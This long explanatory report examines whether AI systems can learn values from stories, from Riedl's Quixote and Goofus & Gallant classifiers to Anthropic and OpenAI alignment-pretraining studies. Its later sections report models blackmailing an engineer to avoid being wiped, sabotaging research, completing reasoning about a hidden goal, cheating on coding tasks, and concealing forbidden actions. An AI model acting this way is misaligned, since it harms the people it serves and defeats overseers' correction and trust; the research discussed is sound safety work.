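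The program had therefore learned nothing about theft itself. Riedl accepted this in a comment quoted in LessWrong's link post about the proposal. He said Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after reading and emulating its stories. The children who confessed after hearing about George Washington may also have just been copying him.

### Robbery World

The same method can train a program to rob a bank. Harrison and Riedl did this deliberately because they also wanted to help people create believable video game characters. Robbery World has a robber called John, a bank teller called Sally, and the police. The program controls all of them and has 97 possible actions, such as showing a gun, handing over an item or pressing the alarm. A run ends when John escapes with the money, is arrested or dies.

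Harrison and Riedl first tried two simple rewards without any stories. When they rewarded the program for reaching any ending, it had the police arrest John before he took anything. When they rewarded it for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with anyone. Both solutions are efficient, but neither is how people imagine a bank robbery.

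They then used 60 stories in which online workers described how they thought a bank robbery would happen. In one, John shows Sally his gun and leaves with the money, Sally calls the police, and John is convicted. Cleaning and recombining the stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only in the order of events. Once the events had been matched to actions by hand, the program acted out a robbery that followed one of these plots.

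Harrison and Riedl also had the software match events to actions. It scored each pair for similarity and accepted only those above a set threshold. The threshold greatly affected how many plots remained.

| Similarity threshold | Plots remaining | What the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,936 | John shows Sally the gun even when the plot calls for something else, such as seeing her |
| 0.7 | 52 | A robbery much like the one from matching by hand |
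| 0.8 | 3 | A robbery without the police |

At a setting of 0.8, the software found no match between the police's actions and the events that involved them, so the plots no longer included the police. The robber is punished in the sample story, but a program trained at this setting has no arrest to act out. The workers who judged trickster motifs for Michalopoulos and Xue had a similar problem when a short description left out how the story ended.

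The stories in both worlds convey a descriptive norm, which is how an event normally goes. The worlds differ in whether people also approve of what they expect. People expect a customer to pay for medicine and think it right, so the program seems well behaved in Pharmacy World. They also expect a bank robber to pull a gun but don't think he should, and the program learns to pull one just as readily.

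### Do heroes show what a culture values?

Riedl's larger plan was to give a machine all of a culture's stories, not just accounts of one errand. The plan assumes that fictional protagonists can be seen, as he wrote, as "enacting the values of the culture to which they belong". He told Science Friday that authors cannot help putting their own values into what the protagonist does, and that villains tend to get what they deserve.

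The interviewer objected that a machine would learn from television that life was all about shooting. Riedl replied that antiheroes were still "a vast minority" and that a learning system would pick out whatever appeared most often. He therefore opposed selecting only morally improving stories. In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, he says that anyone who curates the stories is claiming to know better than all of society what is right, and that more examples make it easier to find the average behaviour.

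The master thief is a hard case for this assumption because he is the protagonist and saves his life by drugging soldiers and tricking a countess out of her ring. A program rewarded for acting like him would learn to do the same. His father's remark that "a thief is still a thief" might correct the lesson, but Quixote kept only events that matched an available action, so it would have discarded the remark.

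Riedl may well be right that such heroes are a minority, since Michalopoulos and Xue found antisocial characters in only a small share of Berezkin's motifs. But an average over all stories is little help to a program that has to get a horse past a guard. Most tales about that situation have a hero who tricks the guard, because the story would be dull if the hero asked permission and went home.

Riedl recognised part of this problem. He wrote that people often tell stories to highlight something unexpected, so the norm may be the opposite of what happens in them. He also thought all stories interesting enough to tell were in some sense outliers, much as Thompson wanted every motif to be out of the ordinary. Quixote avoided the difficulty by using plain accounts of ordinary procedure, so neither test world shows whether a culture's own stories would reveal its values.

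Even if the assumption is true, it could lead to a bad result. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar suggestion, that machines could learn values partly from films and other cultural products. An article in Slate criticised his suggestion, asking whether a machine should learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*. That film celebrates the Ku Klux Klan, and its heroes do display its makers' values.

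### Inferring goals from behaviour

Quixote's designers took it for granted that the program should act like the characters. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to work out what someone wants by looking for a reward that would explain their behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that any such method must assume something about how preferences lead to behaviour. The usual assumption is that people do roughly what best achieves their goals.

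People often don't, however, and their mistakes follow patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They described the person with two parts. The reward function, R, gives a score to each possible action in each situation according to what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and error. If π is the person's behaviour in every situation, then

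p(R) = π.

The observer knows only π, and many pairs of p and R produce it. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner, −p, that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A woman who wants money and is good at getting it behaves exactly like a woman who wants to be poor but gets every decision backwards. Seeing more of her behaviour does not show which explanation is right, because both fit all of it.

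Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

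One of their examples is a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and believe, judging by her cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and his confidence has convinced her that his hand is better. Calling makes sense in both cases, even though the goals are opposites. In practice, an observer could tell them apart by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she is trying to get what she wants.

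Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. They do not conclude that people's wants are unknowable. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a machine would also need some of them to infer what people want.

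Telling a story is also behaviour, and it raises the same difficulty. Someone who tells of a successful thief may admire him, or may want to show listeners how convincing a thief can be. Stories offer more evidence than silent behaviour because, as Riedl noted, they can state what characters are thinking. But a reader still needs assumptions to interpret the words, for example to decide whether the Grimms' narrator is joking when calling the little peasant "innocent".

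### Three explanations for a trickster tale

To see what kind of evidence would help, suppose a program has ten tales from one village, and in each a trickster cheats somebody and ends up rich. The program starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of three explanations: the villagers think deceit is good, they think success is good however a person achieves it, or they tell the tales as a warning about cheats.

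The program uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities. It multiplies each one by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a trickster has an 80 per cent chance of winning in any tale under all three explanations. This is reasonable even for warnings, because nobody needs to be warned about a cheat who always fails. The chance of ten wins is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, under each explanation, so the probabilities stay at one third. More tales of the same kind would not change them.

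The program then learns that the villagers also praise an honest heroine who grows rich, and that a grandmother ends a trickster tale by warning the children about people like the trickster.

| Explanation | Chance of ten trickster wins | Chance of praise for the heroine | Chance of the grandmother's remark | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit is good | 0.107 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Success is good | 0.107 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14% |
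| This is a warning | 0.107 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 83% |

The first column is the same throughout, so it cancels out. Multiplying the other two gives 0.02, 0.08 and 0.48, and the last is 83 per cent of their total, 0.58. The praise for the heroine counts against the idea that the villagers value deceit itself. The grandmother's remark then distinguishes a warning from simple admiration of success.

These figures depend on assumptions about people. The 0.1 means that villagers who admire tricksters would rarely warn children about them. But if the grandmother was speaking in front of a visiting folklorist, and villagers who admire tricksters would give such a visitor a respectable moral half the time, the 0.1 becomes 0.5. The probability of a warning then falls to 49 per cent, and the probability of admiration of success is 41 per cent.

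### Goofus and Gallant

Riedl, Harrison and their colleagues next turned to *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights* in which the moral judgement is already clear. It shows two boys in everyday situations, where Gallant always behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. Like the two girls in "Frau Holle", the boys let the reader compare good and bad conduct directly.

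For *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from Goofus and Gallant strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns, labelled Gallant's actions normative and Goofus's non-normative, and trained several programs on half of the sentences. The best program, based on the early language model BERT, classified 91 per cent of the other half correctly. Before training on the strip, BERT was right only 61 per cent of the time.

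The trained program was less accurate on other kinds of story. It correctly classified 74 per cent of plots from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and 65 per cent of events from science fiction summaries. Extra training on each kind of story raised these figures to 84 and 87 per cent. But the researchers had first reduced *Plotto* from 1,462 plots to 900 by removing the openly racist or misogynistic ones, and then dropped those on which their judges disagreed too much. They also asked the judges to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, which is not quite the same as asking whether it would be wrong.

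Frazier and colleagues acknowledged that the strip teaches American norms, and that somebody could swap the labels to train a program that favours bad behaviour. Swapping the labels is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed signs. The sentences describe what the two boys do, but the labels determine which boy's behaviour the program favours.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues later used the classifier to guide programs through text-based games (*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, 2021). In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way includes beating an informant and shooting the robber. A program rewarded only for finishing the task favoured the violent route. Two of the three programs that used the classifier nearly always took a longer, peaceful route, and the third usually did.

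However, the results depended on how people had worded the actions. With one of three sets of descriptions, an otherwise peaceful program mixed the two routes. On average, the classifier's ratings leaned normative for shooting the robbers and non-normative for walking south.

*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) continued the work on the strip, adding pictures and 27 social principles, such as being responsible. Human annotators often chose different principles for the same panel, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose them and asked people to check a sample. Their classifier for good and bad conduct had trouble with the case of a boy who tells his father that he thinks he has broken his camera and is sorry. The case combines a bad deed with a good confession, as the story of Washington and the cherry tree does.

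### What replaced this work

By then, most researchers had moved to other methods. Delphi, a 2021 system, learned from a large collection of moral judgements about everyday situations, some of them from online forums. Developers now usually start with a large model trained on general text and then adjust its behaviour. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists several sources for this adjustment, including human feedback, model-generated examples, and written norms.

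In training from human feedback, people commonly compare two answers, and the model is trained to be more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains that this resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but uses people's stated preferences instead of expert demonstrations. *Learning from Failures* (2025) combines the two methods by applying inverse reinforcement learning to pairs of preferred and less preferred answers, to recover a reward that would explain the choices.

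Researchers still use traditional stories, but partly to test language models rather than to teach them values. *MORABLES* (2025) uses historical fables to measure how well the models reason about morals.

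## Language models trained on stories and other cultural text

Quixote learned from at most a few hundred short stories, which people had written on request about a single errand or crime. Developers now commonly start by training a large language model on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), many of them from the web, and almost nobody wrote that text with the model in mind. The tales of the Grimms, Perrault and Uncle Remus are all free online, so a current model has almost certainly processed "The Little Peasant" many times, along with many arguments about its meaning.

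### How a model learns from a story

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of whatever text it is given. If the text is "Puss in Boots" and the king has just asked the field workers who owns the meadow, a good prediction is "the Marquis of Carabas", whether or not the workers are lying. The model learns to predict a swindler's speech in the same way as an honest character's, and it would be worse at predicting text if it could continue only the honest character's.

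Predicting a story well also requires some representation of what the characters want and believe. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from a Claude model that had only been pretrained. (They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.) In the story, Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job, and doesn't know that he wants it himself. In the ending the model wrote, David gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances.

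Marks and colleagues use the word "personas" for the characters that a model learns to produce. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour in a second stage, called post-training. On this account, post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant that users talk to. Each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant, making it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

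This explains an odd result. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for in good faith, the model also began, in unrelated conversations, to express a wish to harm people. Nearly the same training did not have this effect when the users explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who writes insecure code is probably malicious, unless they are just doing what the user asked.

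Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If it is roughly right, a model trained on "Puss in Boots" learns how a cat in a fairy tale behaves, but this need not make the Assistant lie. The cat's behavior affects the Assistant only as far as training connects the two.

Fictional AIs are a closer match. In one test, experimenters wrote the first words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Claude's later training is unlikely to have encouraged that goal, so the model probably drew it from what people have written about AI.

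### Predicting a norm, stating it and following it

A language model can represent a norm well enough to predict what a village would say about a thief, and it can state the norm by telling a user that theft is wrong. Neither ability shows what the model will do when it controls somebody's bank account and stealing would help it finish a task.

Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment", meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend, show that a model can state a norm correctly and still break it. In one fictional scenario, a model handles a company's email, which shows that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. They often wrote in their reasoning that this could be considered blackmail, then argued that being shut down would prevent them from achieving the goal they had been given.

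Tests with fables mostly measure whether a model can recognise a norm. In *MORABLES*, models had to match fables to their morals, and only the largest did well. Even those gave inconsistent answers when the researchers changed the form of the test, and altered versions showed that they relied on memory. A right answer about one familiar tale is poor evidence of understanding, because a model can connect "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" with lying from the many web pages that do so, without working anything out from the plot.

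Training can also change what a model does without teaching it a rule it can state. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared models trained on reactions that express a negative belief, such as being incapable, with models trained on the positive counterpart. In most comparisons, the "incapable" models were 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more likely to answer "I don't know". The "worthless" models were less likely to state a need of their own. All of them still refused at least 94 per cent of harmful requests, so the training had not made them generally worse behaved. This suggests that a character's reactions can affect a model's conduct even when the text states no moral. But a folktale in which a narrator reports what a character did is a different kind of text from a first-person reaction.

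### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs

The most direct evidence that stories can change a model's conduct comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). In *Teaching Claude Why*, they studied why Claude 4 models had chosen blackmail in the scenario with Kyle, and how to stop it. They concluded that the models' later training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not adequately cover situations where a model had to act by itself. They think the model therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

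Readers of fiction will find this plausible, because an author who mentions an affair in the first chapter usually intends a character to use it. Propp argued that gifts appear in Russian tales because the plot needs them, and the same may be true of the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found some support in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Later training seemed to help less the further the character was from the one it had shaped.

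They first tried to fix this by training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime), this reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when they used new transcripts in which the AI also discussed its values and why it was refusing. It fell to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much material.

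Three million tokens of advice conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI helps the user think it through, matched the result from 85 million tokens of temptations. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19 per cent instead of 1.

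In another part of the project, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write openly fictional stories about AIs that behave in line with the constitution. They then trained a model on these stories before teaching it to chat. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. The narrator explains what the AI character is thinking, how it sets limits and how it stays calm.

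Training on 14 million tokens of such stories, with no other change, significantly reduced misbehaviour. In a later experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to a collection of documents about the constitution, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The largest mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through further training with reinforcement learning.

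These are large effects, but a model that blackmails somebody in 19 per cent of trials is not safe. It is also unclear which feature of the stories helped. Kutasov and colleagues thought it was the characters' psychological health, but they accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. They did not report a comparison with stories about kind people or animals.

The Washington story closely matched the situation of the children who heard it, whereas Anthropic's stories had little in common with the test except that both involved an AI. Most folktales give a language model neither a similar character nor a similar situation, since they aren't about AIs or tasks like handling email.

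Folktales also rarely explain a good choice the way these stories do. Frau Holle tells the girl she is getting the gold because she was industrious, which explains the reward but not why the girl should shake the apple tree. In Anthropic's experiments, showing the right action alone had much less effect than showing it with the thinking behind it. If that holds for traditional stories, a model would learn more about conduct from Hollow Horn Bear's conversation with his daughter than from a plain summary of what Iktomi did.

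### Changing how AIs appear in pretraining text

Kutasov and colleagues started from pretrained models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch so they could control what the training text contained about AI. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens in total. One was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including science fiction villains such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents. The documents for one model showed AIs behaving badly, and those for the other showed them behaving well.

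The invented documents included science fiction passages and film synopses, but also research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts. Each described an AI choosing between a good and a bad action and explained why it rejected the alternative. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the bad one.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, scenarios without matching documents |
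|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model with extra bad examples chose badly about half the time on the matching scenarios, as random choice would, and less often on the others. The good examples had a much stronger effect, which extended to scenarios that none of the documents had covered. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last tenth of training.

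All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to identify and correct.

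Choosing between two written options is closer to stating a norm than to acting on it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents in more realistic settings. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained two copies on 230,000 documents of one kind or the other. A typical good document is a synopsis of a film called "The Watcher Within", in which an AI monitoring a data centre chooses honesty over deception. The researchers then trained both copies, and a third trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

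On the two-option scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. In open conversation, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming problems they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

More surprisingly, on some conversational tests, the models trained on either set of documents behaved as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did best on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that training on stories about such failures, however they end, may make the failures more salient and good behaviour easier to learn. A Navajo parent could give a similar reason for telling children about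 Coyote's misbehaviour.

The blackmail test was an exception, where the good documents helped more than the bad ones, as in Anthropic's results. The two projects' results differ on how much else changes. Nobody can yet say why, because the projects used different documents, models and later training. The amount of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw an effect with 14 million.

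More recent experience at Anthropic also favours caution. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It mentions that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. It also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their stated reasons may become a worse guide to why they acted.

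Lindsey was writing about alignment training in general, not stories in particular. Kutasov and colleagues had already found one case of the problem. Training directly on temptations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on their stories and advice produced better audit results. It is harder to judge whether those results were good enough, because an audit can only test for the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of.

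### Fables written by models, and motifs found by them

None of these experiments varied the number of tricksters in a model's training data. Tice and colleagues' list of blocked terms filtered out text about robots but not tales about tricksters such as Reynard the Fox. Most research on language models and traditional tales has studied other tasks, such as writing new fables or labelling existing ones.

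*TF1-EN-3M* (2025) presents three million short fables written by mid-sized language models for training smaller ones. In the paper's evaluations, the fables were coherent and had clear morals. Their coherence and clarity make them useful for teaching a small model to write fables, but are not evidence that a model trained on them would behave well.

The fables' clarity also makes them unlike the Coyote stories, whose moral Navajo speakers often prefer to leave unstated. A model that learned what a traditional story is from three million such fables would predict a lesson where many tellers did not state one.

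Models are already good at finding motifs. Arčon, Robnik-Šikonja and Tratnik (2025), in *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 read variants of Cinderella and answer yes or no for each of 15 motifs from the tale-type index, such as a cruel stepmother or a slipper test. On 13 English texts that people had coded by hand, the model matched the human coding in 98 per cent of 195 answers. The researchers then ran it on 110 variants, 33 of them in Slovene. They had hand-coded only the 13 English texts, so the model's accuracy on the Slovene ones is less certain.

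The index did worse than the model. Of the 15 motifs that supposedly define the type, only three appeared in about two thirds or more of the 77 variants from outside Slovenia: the cruel stepmother (75 per cent), the stepdaughter heroine (70 per cent) and the slipper test (66 per cent). Most of the others appeared in fewer than a third, and glass shoes were rare. When a motif didn't quite match, the model usually added a note, for example that the helpful animal was a cow and not a bird. Arčon and colleagues used these notes to draw up a list of broader motifs, but they took the wording from Thompson, and some of it fitted badly. For example, "stepdaughter heroine" became "victorious youngest child", which left out every heroine who wasn't the youngest.

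The model also took words literally. It gave different answers for "clothes produced by magic" and "magic clothes", and the researchers had to change "flight" to "hurried escape" because "flight" has other meanings. In earlier work that Arčon and colleagues describe, smaller models classified how news articles used motifs. A reporter might, for example, call a company's offer a Trojan horse and assume that readers know the story. The best model was right only 41 per cent of the time.

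This kind of coding could fix some weaknesses in Michalopoulos and Xue's statistics on tricksters. A model could read every available variant in full, instead of judging short descriptions, and record who deceived whom, who was better off and whether anyone objected. It could also count the variants.

Endorsement would be harder to code automatically. Arčon and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which GPT-4 extracted morals from many kinds of narrative, including folktales. A model can do this well and still report only the moral that most readers would find, or the one that the most websites repeat. John Watchman's chipmunk makes the same sound as the chipmunk in a sacred story, and the point of the scene may depend on recognizing that sound. A model given only the tale's English text would have no basis for mentioning the connection. The safest use of automatic coding is therefore to have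 the model record what happens, quote any comment by the teller, and leave the moral blank where the teller gives none.

### What to do with tales of rewarded deception

Anyone who selects training text for its values could remove stories like "Puss in Boots", add commentary to them, or leave them unchanged and rely on later training.

The best case for removal starts from the gap that Kutasov and colleagues found. Developers cannot foresee every situation, and in those their training does not cover, a model may fall back on what it learned first. It cannot fall back on a pattern that was never in the text. Removing most discussion of AI reduced bad choices in Tice and colleagues' models from 45 to 31 per cent. Wilhelm Grimm's cuts are a respectable precedent for editing stories for a young audience. For a small model that only tells bedtime stories, removal might be sensible.

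Filtering doesn't seem worthwhile for a general model. In the same experiment, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. Deceit is also harder to isolate than talk of robots. A filter that removed the cat's lies would probably also remove the huntsman who spares Snow White, La Fontaine's warning about flatterers, and most advice on avoiding fraud. If it removed only folktales, the model would still learn about successful liars from novels, court reports and history.

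The evidence for commentary is better. The experiments with insecure code suggest that the context of an act can change what a model learns from it. OpenAI makes a similar point about undesirable data, which earlier research found could even be beneficial when put in proper context. Storytellers have long provided such context. The Ashanti narrators who announced that they did not really mean what they were about to say were telling listeners how to take the story, much as changing the requests gave the code a different context.

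There are far too many tales for folklorists to annotate, so a model would have to write most of the commentary, and it would be likely to give the obvious moral. Toelken needed decades, and a good deal of correction from Navajo friends, to learn what the prairie dog tale was for. If every Coyote story came with a confident note about greed, some of the notes would be wrong, and a model trained on them would learn those mistakes as facts about the Navajo. It would be better to attach what named tellers and listeners said, including where they disagreed, and to leave other tales without a note.

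The case for keeping everything depends partly on later training having a strong effect. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, regards pretraining as a "minority influence" on a model's alignment and thinks post-training matters much more. OpenAI also found that further training had more effect than either set of documents in tests that differed from the original scenarios.

It also rests on what a model needs to learn about people. Someone who asks whether a flattering email from a stranger is genuine needs a model that can predict what a swindler would write next. A model trained without the fox and the crow, or anything like them, would be easier to fool and worse at protecting its users. It would also misinterpret honest people, and could not explain why enslaved storytellers enjoyed Brer Rabbit's escape or why a man who would never cheat his neighbour laughs at the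 parson in the pigeon-house.

Larson (2026), in *Talking to Extraordinary Objects*, gives a related reason to keep folktales, although her subject is how people might talk to machines. She thinks the sexism, racism and potential for abuse in folktales make them unsuitable as a source of specific guidance, but she values them as a place where people can try out ideas. One of her examples is the mirror in "Snow White", which answers every question truthfully and so feeds the queen's jealousy and points her to her victim. A collection limited to stories that reward honest characters might keep the mirror as a good example.

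A model trained without trickster stories would very likely understand people worse, but these experiments did not test this. Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, not text about deceit. A proper test would train one model with stories of successful deception and one without, then measure separately how well each detects fraud and how often each deceives its users.

Keeping everything is also risky if later training often generalises as poorly as Lindsey reports. A developer can reduce that risk without removing the tales. In Tice and colleagues' models, examples added in the last tenth of pretraining had most of the effect. Most of the text could therefore include the cat and the master thief as people told them, and the final stage could pair tales with what their tellers said about them.
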